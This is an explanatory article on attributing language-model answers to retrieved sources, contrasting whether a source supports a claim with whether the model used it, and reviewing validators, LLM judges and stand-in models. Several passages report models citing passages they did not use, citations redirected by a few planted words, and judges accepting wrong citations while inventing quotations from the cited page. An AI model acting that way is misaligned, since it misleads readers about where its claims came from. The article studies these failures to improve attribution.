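# Using the generating model itself to attribute an answer to its sources

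## Two questions about a source: does it support the answer, and did the model use it?

A large language model can draw on two stores of information when it answers a question. One is its parametric memory, which is the information it learned in training and holds in its numerical parameters. The other is the prompt, which is the text it is given. Many question-answering systems first search for documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and many of these systems show citations beside the answer. Attribution means identifying which of those documents an answer, or part of an answer, came from.

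An answer can "come from" a source in two senses, which *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) puts as the questions "Could this source support the claim?" and "Did this source cause the claim?" We can answer the first by comparing the source with the claim, whoever wrote them. The second is about what happened inside a particular model when it wrote the claim, which the texts alone may not show.

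Take an invented example. Somebody asks a model, "When did the Brooklyn Bridge open?" The search step puts three short sources into the prompt:

- Source A: "The Brooklyn Bridge opened to traffic in May 1883, joining Manhattan to Brooklyn."
- Source B: "Work on the Brooklyn Bridge began in 1870 under Washington Roebling."
- Source C: "The Metropolitan Opera opened its first house in New York in October 1883."

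The model answers: "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883."

### Support

A source supports a claim when it gives good grounds for it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard precise criterion, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to *P*, *s*". For example, the hearer would affirm "According to Source A, the Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883", but not the same statement with Source B or Source C in place of Source A.

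The test requires a sentence that makes sense by itself once the reader knows when it was written. If the model had replied only "in 1883", we would have to use the question to expand the reply to "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" and test that. Linguists call the expanded sentence an explicature. Rashkin and colleagues ask human annotators first whether they can interpret the output without seeing the source, and only then whether the source fully supports all of it. The whole output fails if even one detail is slightly changed or the wording is misleading.

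Support may still take some reasoning. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a source gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the month of his first solo album (November 1968). This supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, though no sentence in the source gives his age. The test doesn't check whether the source is true. If Source A had misprinted the year as 1888, the answer "1888" would pass. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to a separate measure.

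Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, list three ways a source can support a claim. It can contain the claim's exact words, contain a paraphrase of the claim, or logically entail it. Source A fails the exact-match test because "to traffic in May" interrupts the phrase, but it meets the other two. Entailment models, which are trained to judge whether one text follows from another, automate the logical test. Worledge and colleagues also point out that none of these kinds of support depends on the model. The same sources would support the same sentence if a different model, or a person, had written it.

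### Use, and the log-probability of an answer

Here, a model used a source if the source changed what the model wrote or how probable that text was. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call the search for such sources contributive attribution, and the search for sources that support the answer corroborative attribution. Both terms come from Worledge and colleagues, who had applied "contributive" to training data. *ContextCite* applies the idea to the prompt.

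Measuring use requires a little arithmetic. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given everything so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since products of many small numbers become unwieldy, researchers take logarithms and add. For an answer R with tokens r₁ to rₙ, a context C holding the sources, and a question Q:

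log p(R | C, Q) = log p(r₁ | C, Q) + log p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) + … + log p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose, for simplicity, that each word of "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" is one token, and that the model gives the six words probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.43, and its natural logarithm is about −0.85. We then delete Source A from the prompt and score the same sentence again. If the probability of "1883" drops to 0.3 and the others don't change, the log-probability falls to about −1.95. Source A's leave-one-out score is the size of this drop, 1.10, which means the answer is a third as probable without Source A.

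One can also score part of the answer, such as "1883" here. Cohen-Wang and colleagues do this by holding the earlier part of the response fixed and counting only the tokens of the chosen statement.

How much a model uses a source is also a matter of degree. In the invented example, a model with the date firmly in its parameters might still give "1883" a probability of 0.85 after the deletion. Source A's score would then be about 0.06, small but not zero. Any cutoff between sources that mattered and sources that hardly did is a choice.

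Some researchers doubt that this kind of experiment is sufficient. Van Dort and Heuss argue that one cannot observe use from inputs and outputs, because a model can print identical text whether it took the information from a document or from memory, so one has to examine its internal computation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues apply a less strict standard, reasoning that if a source led to a response, removing it should substantially affect that response. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. A single answer does not show where its information came from, but the model's behaviour over several altered prompts may. However, the altered prompts cannot directly show how the model computed its answer to the original prompt.

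### Four combinations

Suppose Source A supports the year given in the answer, and the model took the year from Source A. If the year in Source A were changed to 1891, the answer would change too. A citation to Source A would be correct about both support and use.

In the *supported but not used* case, the sources and the answer are word for word the same as in the previous case, so a reader can't tell the two apart from the text. But here the year came from the model's parameters, and the model would have written 1883 even without the sources. Citing Source A anyway would be what *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls post-rationalisation, which means settling on an answer first and then finding a document that agrees with it.

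Models sometimes cite passages they did not use. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took answers that shared a date or number with the retrieved passages, replaced that value in the passages with a false one, and asked again. A model that repeated the original value had answered from memory. Six open models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters did this for 1.2% to 15.7% of claims, and the four models above 1.5 billion parameters still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of those claims.

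I would not lean hard on the exact rates, and neither should a reader choosing a system.

On Qwen2.5-7B, one of the six models, the rate was 4.6% when Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century, so the test may partly measure resistance to absurd dates. A model can also have a fact in memory without using it. Of 220 claims whose value Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any documents, 191 followed the altered passage.

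A model can use a source that doesn't support its answer. Suppose the model had written "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1870" because it mistook the start of construction, given in Source B, for the opening. A search for sources that support the answer would find none, since none of the three says this. A search for sources the model used would find Source B, and anyone who compared it with the answer could see the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give misread sources as a main reason for wanting contributive attribution.

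A source may *neither* support the answer nor be used by the model. Source C is about an opera house. Assume that deleting it leaves the answer exactly as probable as before. Citing it would therefore be wrong in both senses, but it contains "opened", "New York" and "1883", so a model that places citations by matching words could well choose it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, produced such a case. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, a 7-billion-parameter model answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article about him. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead.

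Citations followed the planted words in this way for 14.0% of claims on one set of Wikipedia-based questions and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. These figures measure how easily a few words can redirect a citation, not where the answers came from. Some of the original citations may have correctly identified the sources the model used.

### Who needs which answer

A reader checking a fact needs a source that supports it. If Source A says that the bridge opened in 1883, it is evidence for that date whether or not the model used it. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage that did not produce the claim lacks "confirmatory power". That seems too strong when the reader reads the passage, but it is a fair warning when the reader does not. Van Dort and Heuss describe a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to agree. People without the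 expertise to judge the document may take the citation as a sign that the system looked up the interaction.

An engineer tracing an error needs to know which sources the model used. Finding that no source supports the wrong answer "1870" confirms that there is a problem but doesn't show what to fix. If the error came from Source B, the engineer may need to change the document's wording or how the system splits documents into passages. If it came from none of the sources, it probably came from the model's memory.

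An auditor usually needs to know both whether a source supports the answer and whether the model used it. A firm may promise that its assistant answers only from approved documents, and showing that those documents support the answers doesn't verify that the model used them. To judge whether the advice was sound, the auditor has to check support. Worledge and colleagues make a similar distinction for machine-drafted legal documents, where a reader wants to know both that the text complies with local law and which earlier documents it borrowed from.

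### Faithful and plausible

An attribution is faithful if it matches what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for explanations of model decisions in general. They argued that human ratings can only measure plausibility, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model reached it.

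In the bridge example, the citation "1883, from Source A" is plausible whether or not the model used Source A. The citation "1870, from Source B" looks wrong, but it may be faithful, since the model may have got the date by misreading Source B. In that case it would be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's broad sense, but not by the definition of Wallat and colleagues, who require that the source both support the statement and have a causal effect on it. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no method to be perfectly faithful, and instead ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

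### Forced decoding and unfamiliar text

Forced decoding scores an existing answer by feeding the model the prompt and then the answer, token by token, and recording the probability the model gives to each answer token. It works with any text and any model whose probabilities are available. Someone with full access to the model can also read its internal activations. When the text is the model's own answer and the prompt is the original one, forced decoding repeats the computation that produced the answer, apart from small numerical differences.

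The procedure also returns numbers for text the model didn't write, but they are harder to interpret. A model that would have written "The bridge was inaugurated on 24 May 1883" may give some words in "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" a low probability because of the phrasing, whatever the sources say. Such text is out-of-distribution for the model, meaning that it differs from the model's training data or from what the model would produce, so the model's behaviour on it may be unreliable. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, found a related problem in testing translation models. They recommended building the test sentences from machine-generated text instead of human-written references, to keep the test close to actual use. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented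 Generation*, declined to force an open model through answers written by a closed one because the open model "would not naturally generate the forced answers".

### Three candidates for the job

Three kinds of model could produce the attribution.

- An external validator, a separate model that judges whether a source supports a claim, has only the two texts to go on and can observe nothing of how the answer arose.
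- A stand-in model, a second model forced through the same prompt and answer, shows how the sources affect its own probabilities and internals.
- The generating model, the one that wrote the answer, shows how the sources affect the probabilities and internals from which the answer came.

Using the generating model makes sense when the question is which sources it used, because only that model contains the computation that produced the answer. The model also wrote the answer itself, so scoring it under the original prompt does not give the model unfamiliar input. This second advantage weakens when someone deletes or rewrites a source to test its effect, because the model might not have given the same answer to the changed prompt.

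## External validators, and how they fail on unfamiliar text

Early work on automatic attribution used entailment models as external validators, and their labels on English text closely matched those of human annotators. The procedure is much the same today when the validator is a general-purpose language model.

### From an answer to a set of citations

Suppose the model in the Brooklyn Bridge example had given a longer answer: "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883, thirteen years after work on it began." The prompt contains the same three sources. Source A gives the opening date as May 1883, Source B gives the start of work as 1870, and Source C is about an opera house. Attribution by entailment then takes five steps.

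1. Split the answer into claims that make sense by themselves. Here there are two: "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883" and "The Brooklyn Bridge opened thirteen years after work on it began". Many systems take whole sentences as claims, which is simpler but gives a single verdict on a sentence that may be half right.
2. Pair every claim with every source, which makes six pairs.
3. Score each pair. The entailment model takes the source as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the premise is to entail the hypothesis.
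4. Compare each score with a threshold, such as 0.5.
5. Cite, for each claim, every source whose score reaches the threshold.

With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Source A | Source B | Source C | A and B joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1883 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| Opened thirteen years after work began | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

The validator cites Source A for the opening date. It cites nothing for the thirteen years, because Source A lacks the date work began and Source B lacks the opening date. The basic procedure judges each source separately, so it doesn't include the last column. But Rashkin and colleagues' definition of attribution allows several parts of a source collection to support a sentence together, so a person with both sources would approve the claim.

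A language model acting as judge follows written instructions instead of using a score learned for the task. The judges in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) score relevance and factual support separately, and 0.5 or more counts as a pass. One example in the paper cites a calculus textbook for the false claim that a Taylor series (a way of approximating a function near a point) has only finitely many terms. The citation passes on relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum.

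The validator runs once for each pair of claim and source, so an answer with 20 claims and 50 sources takes 1,000 runs. The validator that Qi and colleagues used has 11 billion parameters, more than any of the models whose answers they attributed.

Joining sources into one premise can let a validator recognize claims that need two sources for support, but testing every combination takes many runs. Fifty sources make 1,225 pairs, so checking 20 claims against every pair takes 24,500 runs, and groups of three would add many more. Joining all fifty takes only one run per claim but doesn't show which sources support it. ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023, starts from citations that a system has already given, so it can join just the cited documents. It checks whether they entail the sentence together, then leaves out each document in turn and checks whether the rest still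 do. However, joined documents are long, and a validator trained on short passages may handle them badly.

### The argument from unfamiliar text

The text a validator checks can differ from its training text in several ways, including length.

1. The validator learned to recognise entailment from examples in certain languages, on certain subjects and of certain lengths.
2. People use the generating model on questions and documents outside that range.
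3. A validator's error rate on text like its training examples does not tell us its error rate on other text.
4. Therefore the validator's errors on those questions and documents are uncontrolled: nobody knows how frequent they are unless somebody measures them there.

A validator may work well on a new subject even if its errors there are uncontrolled. But there is some reason to expect trouble, since entailment models are known to learn shortcuts, such as treating shared words as a sign of entailment. A shortcut that works on the training examples can fail elsewhere, and the score will indicate just as much confidence.

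The argument seems to favour methods that use the generating model. A model that can answer in Telugu has learned some Telugu, so a method that uses its probabilities or internals doesn't need a second model that has also learned the language.

### A test in five languages

Qi and colleagues tested the argument in 2024 on XOR-AttriQA, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents and one-sentence answers in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu. Human annotators had marked whether each document supported the answer. The validator was TRUE, a 2022 entailment model trained mainly on English. They ran it on the original text and on a machine translation into English, and compared it with their own method, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each word in the prompt affected the generating model's prediction. The version of their method reported below needed no human-labelled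 examples for calibration, and the test covered 1,144 examples whose answers the generating model had reproduced.

| Agreement with human labels (%) | Bengali | Finnish | Japanese | Russian | Telugu | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUE, original text | 33.8 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| TRUE, translated text | 82.6 | 83.7 | 90.5 | 81.7 | 82.5 | 84.2 |
| Gradient method, uncalibrated | 81.7 | 80.1 | 89.2 | 84.4 | 81.8 | 83.4 |

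The validator did no better than chance in Telugu and clearly worse than chance in Bengali, so its errors must have leaned heavily in one direction. It probably rejected passages that did support the answer because it could hardly process the script. Its results on English alone would not have revealed this problem.

Translation largely fixed the problem. It raised the Bengali score by almost 49 points and brought the average slightly above that of the gradient method. But it lowered the Russian score, which had been good without translation, by about four points, presumably because the translation lost or changed some details. The gradient method's average depends on how many prompt words it keeps. It was 79.0% when the method kept the three most influential words instead of the top 5%.

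Training a validator for this task worked better still. Qi and colleagues list earlier results by Muller and colleagues (2023) on the full set of 4,720 examples. A multilingual validator about the same size as TRUE agreed with the human labels 86.6% of the time after training on only 250 labelled examples, and 92.2% after training on a million. PaLM 2, a large general-purpose model from Google, reached 94.1% with 250 examples. The uncalibrated gradient method reached 82.7% on the full set, though it had to score many answers that the generating model had not reproduced. The 2024 comparison is therefore good evidence against running an English validator on Bengali, but weak evidence against validators in general.

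The comparison also doesn't show that the gradient method is faithful. The annotators recorded whether a document supports the answer, but they couldn't see what the generating model had used. If the model answered from memory and didn't use a supporting document in the prompt, the annotators would still label that document "yes", while a perfectly faithful method would report that it had no effect. The comparison would count that report as a mistake. Qi and colleagues say they were not trying to establish which method is most faithful, and 83.4% should be read as a score for predicting support.

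### The alarm code

The most telling failure in the same paper occurs on English text. A user asks how a library bar code can set off the security alarm when nobody has checked the book out. One retrieved document, about security systems in general, explains that someone who sets off the siren by accident should be able to stop it by entering a code on the keypad. The generating model's answer includes the statement "False alarms can be prevented by entering the code on the keypad".

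The document describes how to stop an alarm that is already sounding, so it doesn't support a claim about preventing one. TRUE nevertheless classified the document as entailing the sentence. The generating model had also cited this document when prompted to add its own citations. When Qi and colleagues sampled another answer to the question, the model wrote that a person can "cancel the alarm by providing their password at the keypad". TRUE accepted the document again, this time correctly, since the document supports "cancel" but not "prevent". Qi and colleagues attribute the earlier error to the words and subject that the document and the answer share.

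One example can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that unfamiliar text is not the only problem. The question came from ELI5, a set of English questions from an internet forum, and Qi and colleagues had expected TRUE to do well on ELI5 because the material resembles its training data.

They also count the example as a success for their gradient method, which named no document for "prevent" and the right document for "cancel", though this is less clear. Naming no document for "prevent" is right if the question is whether the document supports the sentence. But if the model took the keypad and the code from that document and then garbled what the code does, a faithful method should have named the document, because the model used it.

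### Current validators

Small trained validators' scores still vary a great deal from one kind of text to another. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) includes results for HHEM and AlignScore, two models that judge whether a text is consistent with a source. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the coronavirus, they scored 62% and 67%. On PubMedQA, which uses biomedical abstracts, they scored 59% and 64%. On DROP, where a question may require counting or arithmetic over a passage, both scored 51%, roughly the level of guessing. Much of the decline on DROP probably comes from the reasoning it requires and would remain even on familiar subjects.

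Language models used as judges have learned from far more varied text, so they might avoid the language problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) gives some support for this. Gehrmann asked several models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether summaries in several languages were attributable to the articles they summarised. Accuracy was between 70% and 74%, fairly even across languages, and lowest in English. The models did better than an entailment baseline but worse than a dedicated model trained on the same kind of data. Their correlation with the human labels was 0.42 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the dedicated model. The labels are noisy, since human annotators agreed only 73% of the time, and Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks of the annotation may explain part of the dedicated model's lead.

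Automatic judges may score low in English because the sentences they are given require more inference, not because English is harder to process. In *MEMERAG*, Cruz Blandón, Talur and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label answers to questions originally written in five languages, so that developers could test automatic judges without relying on translated text. In English, 41% of the answer sentences followed from the documents by inference and 9% were direct paraphrases. In Hindi, 6% followed by inference and 41% were direct paraphrases. A judge that did equally well in both languages might therefore be weaker in Hindi than its score suggests.

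Fu and Liu (2025) report less reassuring results in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which tested five models on five tasks in 25 languages and measured whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same across languages. The average Fleiss' kappa was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, which have little training text, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. This need not contradict Gehrmann, because a judge can have the same overall accuracy in two languages while making mistakes on different items. The tasks also went beyond checking whether a source supports a claim.

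Few people may notice the errors in those languages. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found eight papers that used a language model as a judge without checking it against human or reference labels, and three of them judged text in low-resource languages. The survey also cites evidence that judges score too generously where human opinions differ, most of all in lower-resource languages and non-Latin scripts. A lenient judge is dangerous for citations because a reader who sees a citation may not look further.

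Current models fail in a closely similar way to the alarm-code case, and the evidence is much broader. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupted them in controlled ways. He replaced some of the cited cases with unrelated ones, and for other citations he changed only the page number, so that the cited page usually concerned the same dispute but not the point at issue. He gave fourteen model configurations the legal passage and the text of the cited page, and asked whether the citation was on point.

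The models caught 93% to 100% of the citations to an unrelated case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. In one example, the legal passage quotes a court as holding that "statements must be analyzed in context", but the corrupted citation leads to a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation included a sentence about context that it falsely attributed to the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined included a similar invented statement. When GPT-5 missed a wrong citation for a passage containing a verbatim quotation, the quotation was absent from the cited page 92% of the time.

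Verma then wrote a stricter prompt, telling the models to look for quoted words on the page and not to accept a citation for its topic alone. Results on court opinions for four of the configurations, before and after the change, were:

| Model | Wrong pages caught (%) | Valid citations rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 → 77.5 | 34.9 → 49.3 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort | 59.8 → 73.2 | 13.1 → 19.5 |
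| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 → 67.7 | 11.0 → 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 → 51.5 | 4.1 → 5.1 |

Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical without making them more selective. That fits GPT-4o, which rejected half of the valid citations with the prompt. The conclusion seems too harsh on Claude Opus 4.6, which caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and rejected only one point more of the valid citations, although it still missed almost half of the errors. The true miss rates may be a little lower, since some of the "wrong" pages could support the proposition by chance. When legal analysts checked a small sample, they agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

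A more expensive judge may not solve the problem. Leung and colleagues built a long report on 25 topics, from calculus to beekeeping, planted errors in many of its claims, and compared eight language models on 624 pairs of claims and citations. On factual support, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of accepted citations that were good with the share of good citations that were accepted. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The open model GPT-OSS-120B scored lowest but cost about a fiftieth as much per decision. Leung and colleagues treat the eight as statistically indistinguishable because their confidence intervals overlap, but this test can miss a real difference in quality when every judge has marked the same pairs. Their more useful finding for anyone choosing a judge is that models with similar F1 scores differed in whether they tended to accept bad citations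 or reject good ones.

This evidence weakens the argument from unfamiliar text, because its first premise no longer describes the best available validators well. A general-purpose language model has learned from many languages and subjects, and in languages with plenty of text its errors don't seem to follow the language boundary as TRUE's did. The argument still holds for low-resource languages. But unfamiliar language doesn't explain the failures Verma found, which happened in English, on US federal case law. The judges accepted pages on the right topic without establishing that the pages supported the claim.

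Only the practical consequence of the argument remains: a validator needs testing on the kind of text it will judge. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) takes this approach for scientific writing. It treats any single validator's verdict as uncertain and uses reference labels to bound the remaining error.

### Catching a source that the model misread

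The generating model cannot replace validators, despite their weaknesses. Suppose the model in the bridge example misreads Source B and gives the date as 1870. A perfect measure of which sources the model used would identify Source B, and a system that cited Source B on that basis would attach a real source to a false date. To detect the misreading, a person or a validator has to compare the claim with Source B.

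Qi and colleagues report a milder case from their own method. A model explaining why airlines oversell flights began a sentence with "According to a report from Science ABC" and gave figures for a flight with 200 seats. Two of the retrieved documents had "Science ABC" in their titles. One contained the figures, and the other advised passengers on what to ask for if an airline refuses them a seat. The gradient method cited both, because the name in each title had made the same name in the answer more probable. TRUE accepted only the document with the figures. The advice to passengers may well have influenced the wording, so the gradient method was not necessarily wrong that the model used it, but a reader who checked that citation would not find the figures.

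### When the generating model is the judge

A developer could ask the generating model whether each source supports the claims in the answer, but the model would have none of the advantages it had for measuring which sources the answer used. The request starts a new computation on a new prompt, and the model compares two texts as any other validator would. It may be a good validator, particularly if it is a strong model working in a language it handles well, but having written the answer gives it no special authority over whether Source B supports the date.

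Having written the answer might even be a disadvantage. Cruz Blandón and colleagues, citing Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), warn that a judge may favour its own generations, and *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* lists self-preference among the known faults of model-based evaluation. The size of the effect is disputed. Many experiments ask a model to choose between its own text and another model's, but *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may choose its own text because that text is better. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data from an earlier study in which various models chose between texts. It reports that the models shared a preference for model-written text but showed no detectable extra preference for their own.

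If that result holds up, using a different model as the judge would not remove the bias, since the new judge would also favor model-written text. But these experiments mostly concern preferences between texts, and a model that rates its own prose higher may still detect that a source contradicts it. A direct test would give several judges the same claims and sources, vary which model had written the claims, and count the unsupported claims each judge accepted.

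Attribution carries a more specific risk, even if the model has no bias toward its own text. A model that mistook the start of construction for the opening when it wrote the answer may make the same mistake when it checks it. Using a different model as the judge reduces this risk, though perhaps by less than one would hope. In Gehrmann's test, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries. Two judges that were each right about 72% of the time and made independent errors would agree on only about 60%. Some of the extra agreement may come from summaries that the human annotators had mislabelled and both models had judged correctly. The rest would be mistakes that both models made, which neither could have caught by checking the other's verdicts.

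## Why a stand-in model may give the wrong attribution

The generating model is the natural one to examine for the sources it used, but people outside the company that runs it often can't examine it. Providers of closed models return the text and, at best, the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens at each step. Even when the model is open, the compute required can be an obstacle. Measuring the effect of each source by deleting it takes one run per source plus one for the full prompt, so a prompt with 50 sources takes 51 runs of a model that may have 70 billion parameters.

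Forcing the answer through a smaller or more open stand-in model avoids both problems, but it can give the wrong attribution in two ways. The stand-in may rely on different sources from the generating model, even when it would have given the same answer. The answer may also be text that the stand-in would never have written, so the readings come from input unfamiliar to it.

The two models may rely on a source to different degrees. Suppose the generating model took the opening year of the Brooklyn Bridge from Source A, while the stand-in already has the date in its parameters. Both would write "The Brooklyn Bridge opened in 1883". With the probabilities used earlier, Source A's leave-one-out score is 1.10 in the generating model and 0.06 in the stand-in. Anyone who saw only the stand-in's score would wrongly conclude that the year came from the generating model's parameters.

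To see the problem of unfamiliar text, suppose instead that both models know the date equally well, but the generating model writes "The Brooklyn Bridge welcomed its first traffic in 1883", a phrase the stand-in would not choose. Source A contains the words "opened to traffic", which make "traffic" less surprising. With invented probabilities, and no change in the other words, deleting Source A might have these effects:

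| | Generating model | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "traffic" | 0.60 → 0.55 | 0.20 → 0.02 |
| Probability of "1883" | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Leave-one-out score of Source A | 0.14 | 2.36 |

The stand-in's score is about sixteen times as large, and nearly all of it comes from the phrasing.

### Text the stand-in would not have written

The argument against forcing one model through another's answer runs as follows.

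1. When a model writes, it predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens it has already written.
2. Under forced decoding of another model's answer, it predicts each token after words it probably would not have written.
3. A model's behaviour after such words may differ from its behaviour in ordinary use.
4. The attribution comes from the probabilities, gradients or activations at exactly those tokens.
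5. The attribution may therefore describe behaviour that the stand-in would not show in use, let alone the behaviour of the generating model.

It is unclear how much a model's behaviour changes after words it would not have generated itself. Developers train language models by forced decoding, largely on text that people wrote, so training includes many sentences the finished model would never produce. Some models may handle such text well.

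The evidence that others do not comes from machine translation. Vamvas and Sennrich examined a common test in which researchers give a translation model two versions of a sentence, one correct and one with a planted error, and check which version the model assigns a higher probability. They planted two errors that English–German systems almost never make. One replaced a noun with the vague word *Ding* ("thing"), and the other put a noun in the genitive after a preposition that requires the dative. A good test should show that the models rarely make either error. They also planted two errors that such systems do make, dropping the negative prefix *un-* and leaving out a clause.

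Each test had two forms, one built from human translations and one from machine translations. Both were run on large translation models and on smaller "distilled" models, which had learned to imitate the large models' output. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model assigned a higher probability to the correct version.

| Planted error | Large, human text | Large, machine text | Distilled, human text | Distilled, machine text |
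|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague *Ding* | 99.1 | 99.9 | 94.7 | 98.7 |
| Wrong genitive | 95.4 | 99.9 | 91.2 | 99.6 |
| Dropped *un-* | 94.0 | 96.7 | 78.3 | 93.9 |
| Omitted clause | 75.5 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 86.3 |

The distilled models preferred the wrong genitive almost 9% of the time on human text, which would suggest a habit they do not have, but only 0.4% of the time on machine text. Vamvas and Sennrich also measured how far each test set was from what the models would write, by comparing the average log-probability per token of a model's own best translation with that of the test sentence it preferred. For the *Ding* test, the gap was 1.2 on human text and 0.3 on machine text for the large models, and 2.5 and 0.7 for the distilled ones. The distilled models had never trained on human translations, which is probably why testing on those translations gave the most misleading results for them.

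Part of the improvement may come from easier sentences. Vamvas and Sennrich discarded machine translations they could not automatically check against the human ones, and in the test suite they released, the genitive set shrank from 3,404 sentences to 635. But the *Ding* set barely changed in size, and the distilled models still improved by four points on it.

This is good evidence that forced decoding can misrepresent a model, but weaker evidence against stand-ins. The machine translations came from four commercial services, not from the models under test, so they only had to resemble what those models would write. A stand-in with a style close to the generating model's might therefore give sound attributions for that model's answers.

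### From translation tests to attribution

Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) applied this concern to attribution in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*. Their method, PECoRe, finds the words in a translation that depended on the surrounding sentences, and then the words in those sentences that drove the choice. They applied it to the model's own translations instead of human reference translations because of the shift that Vamvas and Sennrich had described. This made the evaluation harder, since they had to align the human annotations with the model's own wording.

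Qi and colleagues built their gradient method on PECoRe and followed the same rule, which left them with much less data. The answers in their multilingual test set came from a public model, which they could run. However, the data set did not record the order in which that model had received the documents, and a different order can produce a different answer. They shuffled the documents up to 200 times for each question, stopping when the model wrote the recorded answer exactly. This worked for 142 of 500 calibration examples (28%) and 1,144 of 4,720 test examples (24%). They based their main results on these examples alone.

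The selection ensures that the model would write the answer itself, but not that it would rely on the same documents as it did originally. The document order that reproduced the answer may not be the original one, and the model may draw on different documents when their positions change. The quarter of answers that were kept may also be unusual, because an answer that the model can reproduce word for word under a shuffled prompt is likely to be short or easy.

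Few studies have directly tested whether text written by another model distorts a stand-in's *attributions*. A clean test would have the stand-in answer the question itself, keep the cases where its answer states the same fact as the generating model's in different words, and compare the stand-in's source scores for the two wordings. Since the stand-in, the prompt and the fact would be the same, any difference in scores would come from the wording.

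Qi and colleagues came closest to such a test in a supplementary experiment that forced the model through all 4,720 answers, including those it had not reproduced. After calibration on human labels, the method agreed with the annotators on 86.9% of the full set and 86.7% of the matched set, which gives no sign of harm. But the experiment also showed the model one document at a time instead of all of them, and calibrated on 500 examples instead of 142. And because the labels concern whether a document supports the answer, agreement with them could stay high even if the method became worse at detecting use. The argument about unfamiliar text is plausible but remains nearly untested for attributions.

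### Same answer, different sources

There is much better evidence on whether models rely on different parts of their input. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compared eleven models from four families (Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini). Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions that each come with a short passage. For each of 3,270 prompts, they computed a model's log-odds, meaning the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". They then deleted one sentence at a time from the instructions, passage or question and recorded how much the log-odds changed, which is the leave-one-out score for a choice between two answers.

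Chlenski and colleagues measured agreement between two models by r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's scores accounts for. Over the 55 pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the log-odds and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. When they deleted single words instead, it was 0.168. Two models can therefore give much the same answers while depending on different parts of the prompt, and they disagree more about which parts matter as the attribution becomes finer.

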